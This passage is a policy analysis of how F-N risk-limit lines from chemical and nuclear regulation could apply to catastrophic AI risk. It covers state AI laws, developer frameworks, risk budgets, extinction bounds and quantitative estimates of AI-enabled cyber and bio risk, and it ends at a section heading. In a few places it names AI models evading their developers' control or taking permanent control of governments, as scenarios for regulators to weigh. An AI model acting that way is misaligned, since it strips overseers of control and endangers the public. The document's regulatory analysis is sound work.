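Fairness justifies an F-N limit less well than it justifies a limit on individual risk. Suppose 1,200 people live around system A in twelve groups of 100, and the wind direction determines which group an accident kills. Each person's risk is only 10⁻⁵ a year, well within the individual limit, but system A still exceeds the F-N line. The regulator must then argue that preventing a disaster is worth more than preventing the same number of separate deaths.

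How much more a death counts in a large accident depends on the harm function. If an accident's harm is the square of its deaths, each of the 100 deaths counts as much as 100 single deaths. The price then falls to £5 million per equivalent single death, which is about twice HSE's value and well within a factor of ten. With an exponent of 1.4, the price is £79 million, still too high. The regulator could also put a monetary value on the wider damage. With a factor of ten, the measure would pass if that damage came to about £4.8 billion.

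A regulator can also enforce a firm limit without knowing what safety measures cost. This helps because operators know their costs better than the regulator does and have a reason to exaggerate them. But the regulator still relies on the operator's estimate of the accident's frequency, which can be just as hard to check.

The operator may also close the plant instead of paying for the measure. If the plant is worth only £600,000 a year to its owner and to society, closing it costs less than the measure and prevents all 0.012 expected deaths a year, at an implied price of £50 million per death prevented. A spending rule with a factor of ten would not require closure either.

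### Harms other than death

A limit line doesn't require a price on a death because deaths are the only harm it covers. Suppose an explosion kills 20 people and injures 5,000 others badly enough to keep them off work for at least a week. On an F-N curve, it counts as 20 deaths. HSE values each such injury at £45,600, about a fiftieth of its value for a death, so by that measure the injuries add as much harm as another 100 deaths. This could be an underestimate, because the figure is an average for workplace injuries and an explosion may cause severe burns.

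*An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) found that methods in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Wallonia in Belgium calculated different consequences, such as deaths or damage to health. In British pipeline studies, N generally includes people with life-changing injuries. UKOPA therefore values preventing such an injury as highly as preventing a death, although its guide calls this value the cost of preventing a fatality.

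ONR says that a cost-benefit analysis should usually include clean-up costs and other socio-economic harm outside the site. Analysts can do this for a contaminated town, but an economic collapse is harder to value. HSE raises its value for preventing a death as living standards rise, because people become willing to pay more for safety. If a disaster halved everyone's income, values measured beforehand would be a poor guide to the harm.

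Loss of political freedom is even harder to account for. On an F-N curve, a coup that killed 50 people and ended free elections for a generation would count the same as a factory explosion that killed 50, and a bloodless coup would not appear. There is no repair bill from which to estimate the harm, and people would probably disagree widely about how many deaths the loss of freedom was equivalent to.

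A limit line also leaves out an activity's benefits, even when those benefits are lives saved. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support. In such a case, a regulator could subtract the deaths from the lives saved without converting either to money.

HSE allows an activity whose risk is above the limit to continue for "exceptional reasons". However, ONR believes it has no lawful authority to consider national interests such as "keeping the lights on". If a country wants to keep a dangerous power station for its electricity, someone other than the safety regulator has to decide that.

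### Separate lines or a common unit

A regulator that wants to cover more kinds of harm can set a separate limit for each. TU Delft describes a similar approach to Dutch floods, which calculates an acceptable flood probability in three ways and applies the strictest. In its example, a flood kills one in ten of the people exposed, and the limit on individual risk allows a flood probability of 10⁻⁴ a year. The societal limit is the line 0.11/N² from the earlier dike-ring example. It allows 1.1 × 10⁻³ for a flood that kills 10 people, which is looser than the individual limit, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for one that kills 1,000, which is stricter. The third probability comes from weighing the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent.

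If deaths and financial damage have separate limit lines, nobody has to say how much money a death is worth, but the lines can still imply a figure. Suppose a regulator sets the same limit, 10⁻⁴ a year, for accidents that kill 100 or more people and for accidents that cause £1 billion or more of damage. The regulator is then treating 100 deaths as about as serious as £1 billion of damage, or £10 million per death. The same comparison can be made for any law that defines a catastrophe by either deaths or money, as some AI laws do.

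Separate lines also miss combinations of harm. An accident that kills 90 people and causes £900 million of damage is below both thresholds, so neither limit applies. Yet it may be worse than an accident that kills 100 people and causes no damage.

The alternative is to convert every harm into one unit, which need not be money. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, compares countries by their "fatalities and weighted serious injuries" per train-kilometre in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025). An F-N curve could use the same unit on its horizontal axis, but the result would depend on the weight given to an injury.

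For the explosion with 20 deaths and 5,000 injuries, the table compares three possible weights under the limit 0.01/N.

| Weight of one injury | Equivalent deaths | Limit (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1/50, close to HSE's money values | 120 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/10 | 520 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the explosion happens once in 20,000 years on average, its frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. It passes with either of the two lower weights and fails with a weight of one tenth. The result depends on how many injuries the regulator considers as bad as one death, even though the regulator has not put a price on a death.

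## Drawing a limit line for AI catastrophe

A limit line needs both a number of deaths and a frequency, but the AI laws in California and New York give only a number of deaths.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a single incident (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

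The final death threshold is almost the same as the 50 deaths in HSE's criterion, but "foreseeable and material" replaces HSE's frequency of once in 5,000 years. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a yearly chance of one in 5,000 is material.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires the same kind of safety framework. In the framework, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These are capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. A developer may add a probability, but the laws do not require one.

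Both states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that published a numerical limit could be fined for exceeding it, so developers have a reason not to publish one.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, so that a developer cannot relax them just before a release. But each developer chooses the level of risk it finds acceptable, so two developers could assess the same risk, reach opposite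 decisions and both comply with the code.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

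### What developers have said they will accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. No developer stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability and a severity, and none documented a process for choosing such a limit. Meta scored highest on this part of the review, with 22%.

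Some developers did define the severity:

| Source | Harm to people | Damage | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None given |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | None given |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None given |

Each definition implies an exchange rate between people and money, perhaps unintentionally. The state laws treat $20 million of damage as equal to one person killed or seriously injured, and xAI's figures imply $10 million per death. The laws also give a serious injury the same weight as a death. If an AI system caused the explosion from the previous section, its 20 deaths and 5,000 injuries would count as 5,020 people under these laws.

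Most developers rely on capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. Two models with the same ability to help make a weapon can pose very different risks if one is available only to vetted laboratories and anyone can download the other.

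### Proposals for numbers

Most proposals for numerical limits give the form of the limit but not the numbers. Koessler and colleagues, for example, describe a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage with an AI system must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they use letters for both quantities.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends combining likelihood with severity and suggests a graded scale of harm, with bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. A regulator could draw a stepped limit line by setting a maximum frequency for each band. But the paper's own recommended thresholds are qualitative. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it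 is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *AI risk thresholds* for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The paper proposes that governments first agree on interim thresholds based on computing power and on capabilities such as self-replication. Experts would then refine these into numbers where possible. This would avoid waiting for better data, but it would also postpone deciding how much risk is acceptable.

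*Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, collects risk limits from other fields, such as aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power. For a space launch in the United States, it lists a limit of 10⁻⁴ for the public as a whole and 10⁻⁶ for the most endangered member of the public. The first figure is the expected number of casualties per launch, and the second is that person's probability of becoming a casualty. If everyone exposed faced the same risk, the limit for the public as a whole would be stricter whenever there were more than 100 of them.

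### Which deaths count

Deaths from a chemical plant accident are usually easy to attribute, because they follow from a fire or a leak at the plant. An AI system may be only one of several causes of the deaths. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to plan the release of a toxin that kills 1,000 people. The model corrects one mistake in the plan, but the group also needs equipment, money and a trained chemist.

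The American laws count an incident if the model "materially contributed" to the harm. New York's original act was narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it. Under those tests, a developer could have argued that correcting one mistake did not make it responsible for the attack. The broader test counts more accidents, so a limit line with the same numbers is stricter.

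New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also restricts the kind of incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
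- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that gave hospitals the wrong doses and killed 200 patients might not fit any of these descriptions. It would also be unclear whether the deaths counted as one event. If every copy of the model made the same mistake on the same day, the deaths would come from one fault but happen in separate places, like those of the drivers of the faulty car in the first section. A limit line for AI needs a rule for such cases, which could, for instance, count all deaths from one fault within a month as one event.

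Some deaths would belong on two F-N curves. If an AI system hacked a chemical plant and caused an explosion, the accident would count towards both the plant's curve and the AI developer's. This is reasonable when each company has its own limit, since both could have prevented the accident. But an analyst who added the two curves to find a national total would have to count the accident only once.

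### Total risk or added risk

For a chemical plant, total risk and added risk are the same, because without the plant there would be no accident. They are also the same for an AI system that escapes human control. They differ for misuse of AI, because people can commit terrorism and cybercrime without it.

Suppose attacks that kill 1,000 or more people would happen once in 1,000 years without AI, and AI raises their frequency by half. The total frequency is then 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year, and the added frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A limit on total risk would hold developers responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. A limit on added risk avoids this, but applying it requires an estimate of how often such attacks would happen without AI.

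Many developers measure added risk against a baseline that moves. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that total risk can then build up unnoticed. If a rule lets each new model raise the risk by 10% over the one before, ten successive releases can comply and raise it to 2.6 times its original level. If the 10% limit applied to a fixed baseline, the second such release would fail, because the risk would be up by 21%.

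A principle in European transport regulation avoids this drift by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. The baseline risk can therefore only fall or stay the same.

Comparing a developer with its competitors can also hide risk that they create together. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without the stronger ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If two developers have each released a model that enables the same attack, withdrawing only one would achieve nothing, since attackers could use the other. Each developer could therefore claim that its model adds no risk, although the two models together may have doubled the risk of an attack.

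The American laws partly avoid the moving baseline. They exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but New York's text requires that the other source not be a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI the act covers. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. For a limit line, it also seems better to measure added risk against a world without such models and to apply the limit to all developers together.

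### One budget for five developers

Suppose a regulator adopts the line 0.01/N for the whole AI industry. For accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, the limit is 10⁻⁵ a year. If the regulator instead gave each of five developers its own limit of 0.01/N, the industry's total could reach 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If each developer had four models and the limit applied per model, the total could reach 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, twenty times the industry-wide limit.

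To keep the total at 10⁻⁵, the regulator has to divide it among developers. The table compares equal shares with shares proportional to how much people use each developer's models.

| Developer | Share of use | Equal shares (per year) | Shares by use (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 25% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
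| E | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 100% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Dividing the limit equally among developers gives a company an incentive to split in two, as site limits do for chemical plants. Dividing it by use avoids this problem and suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud. It suits loss of control less well, because the most dangerous model may be one that only the developer's own staff use. New York's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

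Use is also hard to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. An open model therefore takes up part of the budget every year after its release, even if its developer goes out of business.

The shares must also allow for developers and scenarios that have been left out. With a sixth developer, each equal share would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Every developer's analysis will also miss some harmful scenarios. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, recommend a stricter threshold when the analysis covers fewer scenarios. If analysts model only biological and cyber attacks, and the regulator thinks these account for half of the risk, they should get only half of the risk budget.

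The five developers' models might fail together, because companies use similar training methods and may copy each other's mistakes. Suppose each developer uses its full equal share of the line 0.01/N on one possible accident that kills 1,000 people. If all five accidents always happen at once, they form a single event with 5,000 deaths and a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is exactly the industry's limit for that many deaths. If the Dutch line, 10⁻³/N², were divided the same way, the joint event's frequency would be five times the limit. As with dike rings, a regulator who chose a slope of 2 would need to know which systems could fail together.

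### Extending existing lines to eight billion deaths

Regulators drew the existing lines for accidents with tens to thousands of deaths. An AI catastrophe could in principle kill far more, up to the world's population of about eight billion. The table shows what four of these lines would allow if extended that far.

| Limit | 1,000 deaths or more (per year) | 1 million or more (per year) | 8 billion (per year) |
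|---|---|---|---|
| British line, 0.01/N | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Hong Kong, with its cut-off | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| UK nuclear, upper level | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of about 80 billion at eight billion deaths. The choice of slope therefore matters moderately for a factory but almost entirely determines the limit for an AI catastrophe. The UK nuclear limit has no slope, so it stays the same however many people die.

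Neither the British nor the Dutch line was designed for this range. The Dutch government drew its line for filling stations, and HSE warned that its own criterion might not suit even dam failures. A frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year is once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe, and no analysis could show that an AI system met such a limit.

The extended lines also allow implausibly little harm from an industry that serves the whole world. By the sum in the section on limit lines, a curve that followed 0.01/N up to eight billion deaths would have about 0.23 expected deaths a year, or about one every four years. That might be a sensible maximum for one chemical site, but here it would apply to all the world's AI developers together.

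A regulator could raise C to allow for the size of the industry, as the Dutch flood study had to do for dike rings. If C were 10, a thousand times higher, the limit would be one event per century that kills 1,000 people, and a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per year that everyone dies. But the regulator would need a reason for choosing 10.

### A bound that needs no slope

If an event would kill everyone, each person's individual risk from it equals the event's probability. For example, if AI has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, each person has a one in 10,000 chance of dying that way that year. Any limit on individual risk is therefore also a limit on the probability of extinction.

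Under HSE's standard for members of the public, a yearly probability of extinction above 10⁻⁴ would be intolerable, and one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ would be tolerable only if developers had made it as low as reasonably practicable. The Dutch legal limit for homes near a hazardous site would rule out anything above 10⁻⁶. If five developers shared a limit of 10⁻⁶ equally, each one's limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁷.

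The argument's only premise is that AI should not expose people to a greater risk than regulators allow a factory to impose on its neighbours. It does not require a slope, a harm function or a money value for a death. Someone who thinks 100 deaths in one accident are no worse than 100 separate deaths should accept it too.

The bound weakens quickly for smaller events. If an event kills a fraction q of the world's people at random, each person's risk is q times the event's probability p, so the limit L requires p ≤ L/q. For a million deaths among eight billion people, q is 1/8,000, and an L of 10⁻⁶ would allow the event once in 125 years. The bound is much stricter if the victims all live in one known place. If the event would destroy a particular city of a million people, each resident's risk is p, so p is again limited to 10⁻⁶. But the regulator would still need an F-N line for a pandemic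 or a worldwide infrastructure failure, whose victims could be anywhere.

Even for extinction, the individual-risk bound is only an upper limit. HSE can tolerate an individual risk of 10⁻⁴ a year around a factory partly because few people live close enough to be exposed to it. Among 300 neighbours, that risk means 0.03 expected deaths a year. Among eight billion people, it means 800,000, and even a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year means 8,000. The British line, if extended to eight billion deaths, would be 800,000 times stricter than a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year.

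The space-launch limits show the same gap. If a launch could kill everyone, the individual limit would allow a probability of up to 10⁻⁶, but the limit for the public as a whole would allow only 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴. A regulator who cares at all about the number of victims should therefore set the limit for extinction below the individual limit, and probably far below it.

### Losses that cannot be undone

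On an F-N graph, the deaths of 7.9 billion people and the deaths of all eight billion are only about 1% apart on the horizontal axis. But 100 million survivors might rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. A smoothly falling limit line cannot represent this sudden increase in loss, whatever its slope.

A vertical cut-off like Hong Kong's would add such a step. The regulator would have to decide where to put it, but nobody knows how many deaths would make recovery impossible. A society that kept its farms, power stations and knowledge might recover from losing half its people, while one that lost them might not recover from losing a tenth.

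Some permanent losses might involve few deaths. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments without killing anyone, the event would be missing from the graph, like the bloodless coup in the previous section. A cut-off based on the kind of event would therefore be better than one based on the number of deaths. The regulator could set one maximum probability for all events from which humanity could not recover and use an F-N line for the rest.

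A yearly frequency is also an awkward measure for something that can happen only once. A probability of 10⁻⁴ a year adds up to about 1% in a century and 9.5% in a thousand years. If the danger came mainly from a few decisions, such as whether to release a much more capable model, it would make more sense to limit the probability of catastrophe from each decision or from all of them combined. Under a combined limit of 10⁻⁴, developers could make 100 decisions that each had a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a catastrophe.

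Experience cannot correct a limit on the risk of human extinction. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan note that several dangerous industries got comprehensive rules only after a prominent accident. They recall that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. After extinction, nobody would be left to tighten the rules, which is a reason to set the first limit cautiously.

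Behrens and Özcan point out that only a complete ban on advanced AI would reduce its risk to zero, so a limit of zero, though simpler, would require one. Choosing a limit below the ceiling of 10⁻⁶ is still a judgement. One precedent is Hong Kong's cut-off frequency of 10⁻⁹, but using it would mean treating extinction as a thousand times worse than the individual bound implies.

### Who may set the limit

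Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, public authorities generally decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within that limit. AI developers instead set their own limits, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of normal practice.

Developers have a conflict of interest in this role. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) concludes that AI companies may underestimate risks, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", to stay below a threshold. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. Raman and colleagues cite another survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

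If developers know their systems best, that is a good reason to let them estimate the risk, but it does not settle how much risk other people should bear. At Canvey Island, HSE calculated the risk and ministers decided that it was just tolerable. The European code leaves both tasks to developers, although officials can now check their work.

One government's decision may not be enough, because an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no AI developers and receive few of the benefits. A chemical plant, by contrast, mostly endangers people who can vote for or against the government that licenses it. CFG argues for international thresholds instead, which national regulators would enforce. Countries could disagree widely about where to set them. The individual-risk bound might be the easiest starting point, because each government would only have to apply to AI the protection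 it already gives its citizens against factories.

### How benefits should count

Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. For risks below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. Their approach resembles HSE's framework, in which benefits matter mainly in the tolerable region. Behrens and Özcan think setting the limit itself involves a trade-off, because every society chooses how much danger to accept in exchange for a technology. Medicines regulators, for example, weigh a drug's side effects against what it cures.

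The many lives AI could save can be compared directly with the deaths it might cause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI reduced that by 1%, it would save 600,000 lives a year and lower the average person's yearly risk of death by 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. Counting only people now alive, this benefit would balance a yearly extinction probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 75 times the Dutch limit and just below HSE's limit.

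One objection to relaxing the limit on this basis is that nobody, including people whom AI does not help, could opt out of an extinction risk the way a patient can refuse a drug. Another is that the calculation compares AI with no AI at all, when the real alternative is often a safer system somewhat later.

Suppose a developer could halve a one-off extinction probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ by waiting a year. The delay would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, but 600,000 people whom AI would have saved in that year would die, so waiting would be better. If the delay reduced the probability by only 5 × 10⁻⁵, it would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, and releasing the system at once would save more lives. Even then, the regulator should insist on the delay if it considers extinction at least 1.5 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

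## Estimating an F-N curve for AI and testing it against a limit

A regulator with a limit line for AI still needs an F-N curve to compare with it. For a chemical plant, the analyst estimates the curve from failure rates, models of how gas spreads and a count of the people nearby. These inputs can be badly wrong, as the gap between the Dutch and British frequencies for bursting gas tanks shows. But tanks fail in much the same way from year to year, and the wind does not adapt to safety measures.

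### Attackers who adapt and models that change

People who misuse AI do adapt. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) looked for data on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware gangs change their methods, and ransoms can rise or fall severalfold within a year, so data more than a year old may already be out of date. The researchers often had nothing newer. Criminals publish little about their attacks and almost nothing about the failed ones, so nobody can look up a success rate, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation.

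Adaptation by attackers also makes a safeguard's effect harder to estimate. If a new valve stops nine in ten gas leaks, the analyst can divide the frequency of leaks by ten. But a filter that would have stopped nine in ten of last year's cyberattacks may stop a much smaller share of future attacks, because attackers will look for ways around it.

In biology, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that variable data and the importance of hands-on laboratory skill make it hard to measure how much AI helps. An estimate for AI systems that escape human control and kill many people has no historical record to start from.

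An estimate for AI also goes out of date quickly. The "current" AI in Murray and colleagues' study was the best available in October 2025, and developers have since replaced it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold could cover the harm expected within 12 months, to match the business year. They note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so an attack that began with this year's model could come after the 12 months end.

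### A yearly frequency for something that may happen once

Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within 50 years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.2% a year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 20 times HSE's upper limit on individual risk.

For a chemical plant, a probability of 0.2% a year means that 1,000 similar plants would have about two such accidents a year. We have only one world in which to observe an AI catastrophe, so for AI the probability measures how strongly the expert expects one.

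The even spread is an assumption too. Each row of the table gives a total risk of 10% over 50 years.

| How the 10% arises | Risk in year 1 | Risk in year 11, if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The same risk every year | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| The same risk every year for ten years, then none | 1.05% | 0 |
| A 10% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the risk is 20% a year | 2% | 0.24% |

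In the last row, the risk falls because ten years without a disaster make it much more likely that AI was safe all along. All three patterns have the same 50-year risk, but with a limit of 1% a year, the first would pass and the other two would fail in the first year. A regulator therefore can't apply a yearly limit if an expert gives only the 50-year figure.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

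Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of rare accidents by breaking them into steps that they can study separately. Ziosi and colleagues list two proposals from 2025 that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, one by Wisakanto and colleagues and one by Campos and colleagues. Murray and colleagues applied the same idea to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does.

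One of their scenarios concerns ransomware groups of about ten people that attack medium-sized companies. Without AI, the calculation is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack, assuming the previous step succeeded. The steps include entering the network, gaining administrator privileges, spreading to other machines and encrypting the files.

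The number of groups comes from another chain of estimates. The researchers started with 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services. They estimated that 200 of these were groups of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and 10 of those got in through software flaws. They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year in total.

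To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if a model could complete particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and these nine assessed only the ransomware scenario above. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model to answer as five security specialists. Based on the simulated specialists' answers, the estimated yearly loss from the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025 was between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger.

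Some results depended more on the method than on AI. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated specialists thought that AI tools could slow down or mislead some attackers. They also often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average.

The models estimate an average yearly loss, so they do not produce an F-N curve, even one with money instead of deaths on the horizontal axis. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that estimating it would need a separate model of extreme events. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons between scenarios may be more useful, for example to a company choosing which defence to improve first.

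### A model that counts deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly risk that one to five people engineer a virus that starts an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. No terrorist has ever caused such an epidemic.

The model compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, AI must raise by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can make an influenza virus. It must also help such people write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. The estimates assume that developers have added no new safeguards.

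| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Other science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus, without AI → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
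| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The last row is the product of the rows above it. Righetti labels the third row as the share who *would* be stopped, but the results fit only if these figures are success rates, the term used elsewhere in the paper. Together the three groups would carry out about 0.008 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the frequency of epidemics rises from about 0.16% to 1.1% a year. The paper's simulations, which draw each input from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

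The biologists account for about three quarters of the attacks without AI, but the other graduates account for 60% with it. This is partly because Righetti assumes that twice as many of those able to attack would try once success looked more likely, an effect nobody can measure in a laboratory.

If an epidemic starts, Righetti expects it to kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, with an average of 2.5 million. These estimates are enough to draw a rough F-N curve for the 0.9% annual risk that AI adds. The table assumes that 95% of these epidemics would kill more than 100,000 people, half more than a million, and 5% more than 10 million. It compares the curve with the British line and a line a thousand times higher, both with a slope of 1.

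| Deaths (N) | Added frequency of N or more deaths (per year) | Limit 0.01/N | Limit 10/N | Times above 10/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 9 |
| 100,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 86 |
| 1 million | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 450 |
| 10 million | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 450 |

Righetti estimates the added risk at between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. Even at the low estimate, the curve would be about 50 times above the higher line at a million deaths. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, but that is precise enough for this comparison. If the curve were close to the limit, the comparison would need a much more precise estimate. The result also covers only one kind of attacker, so the total biological risk from such an AI would be higher.

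### Asking experts for the answer directly

Another method is to ask experts to weigh the evidence themselves and estimate the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and reported their answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

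| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk, but the remaining 0.1 percentage points is ten times the 10/N line's limit for 100,000 deaths.

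Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. A test showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Based on the experts' answers, the risk for 2028 should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But someone who thinks an ability is years away may imagine a far more advanced AI when asked to suppose it has arrived, so the 1.5% could include the effect of abilities that o3 lacked.

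These answers broadly agree with Righetti's estimates, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Righetti used the survey's data and co-wrote the survey study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

Forecasters disagree more about the worst outcomes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biology expert put the risk of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3% and the median generalist forecaster put it at 0.8%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The two groups' estimates differed about fourfold for a catastrophe and a hundredfold for extinction, which is at the far end of the F-N curve, where the limit is lowest.

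### What a record without disasters can show

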